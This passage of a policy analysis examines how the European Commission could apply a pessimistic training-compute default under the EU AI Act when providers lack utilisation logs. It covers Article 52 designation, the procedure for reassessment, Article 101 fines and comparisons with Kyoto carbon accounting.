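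| Designate a model whose provider failed to notify (Article 52(1)) | When the model in fact met the condition for notification | Only if the Commission can show that it did |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, including withholding information or giving misleading information | For missing documents, but hardly for assumed compute |

The criteria for designation under Article 52(4) are the most promising basis for a pessimistic compute figure. They allow the Commission to judge training compute from other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. If a developer has no utilisation log, the Commission can therefore still estimate its compute from cloud bills and electricity use. Carbon market authorities make similar estimates but add a safety margin, which the criteria don't require. A missing log also wouldn't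 be enough for designation, because the Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Before rejecting a provider's argument that a notified model poses no systemic risk, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. The provider can see its file, and business secrets stay protected. But the duties continue while the provider argues its case, and a provider designated under Article 52(4) must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, with reasons that are objective, detailed and new. A developer that found its lost logs a month after designation would face at least five more months of unnecessary duties. The Kyoto rules were fairer because they let countries replace an adjusted figure with a better estimate, and a compute default should do the same.

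The Commission's power to fine already gives large companies a strong incentive to hand over existing records. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for withholding them. Fines give a weaker incentive to create records, because the Commission would have to show that the developer had a duty to make them.

The Commission could announce a default in its guidelines, as it did for modified models. But guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge might ask for evidence that the model actually crossed the threshold. The Commission can also adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but a rule for missing data doesn't clearly fit those powers. A binding pessimistic default would probably need an amendment to the AI Act. Without one, the Commission could still publish the order in which it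 will rely on different kinds of evidence, and say that when deciding which models to investigate, it will use the higher estimate if utilisation is uncertain.
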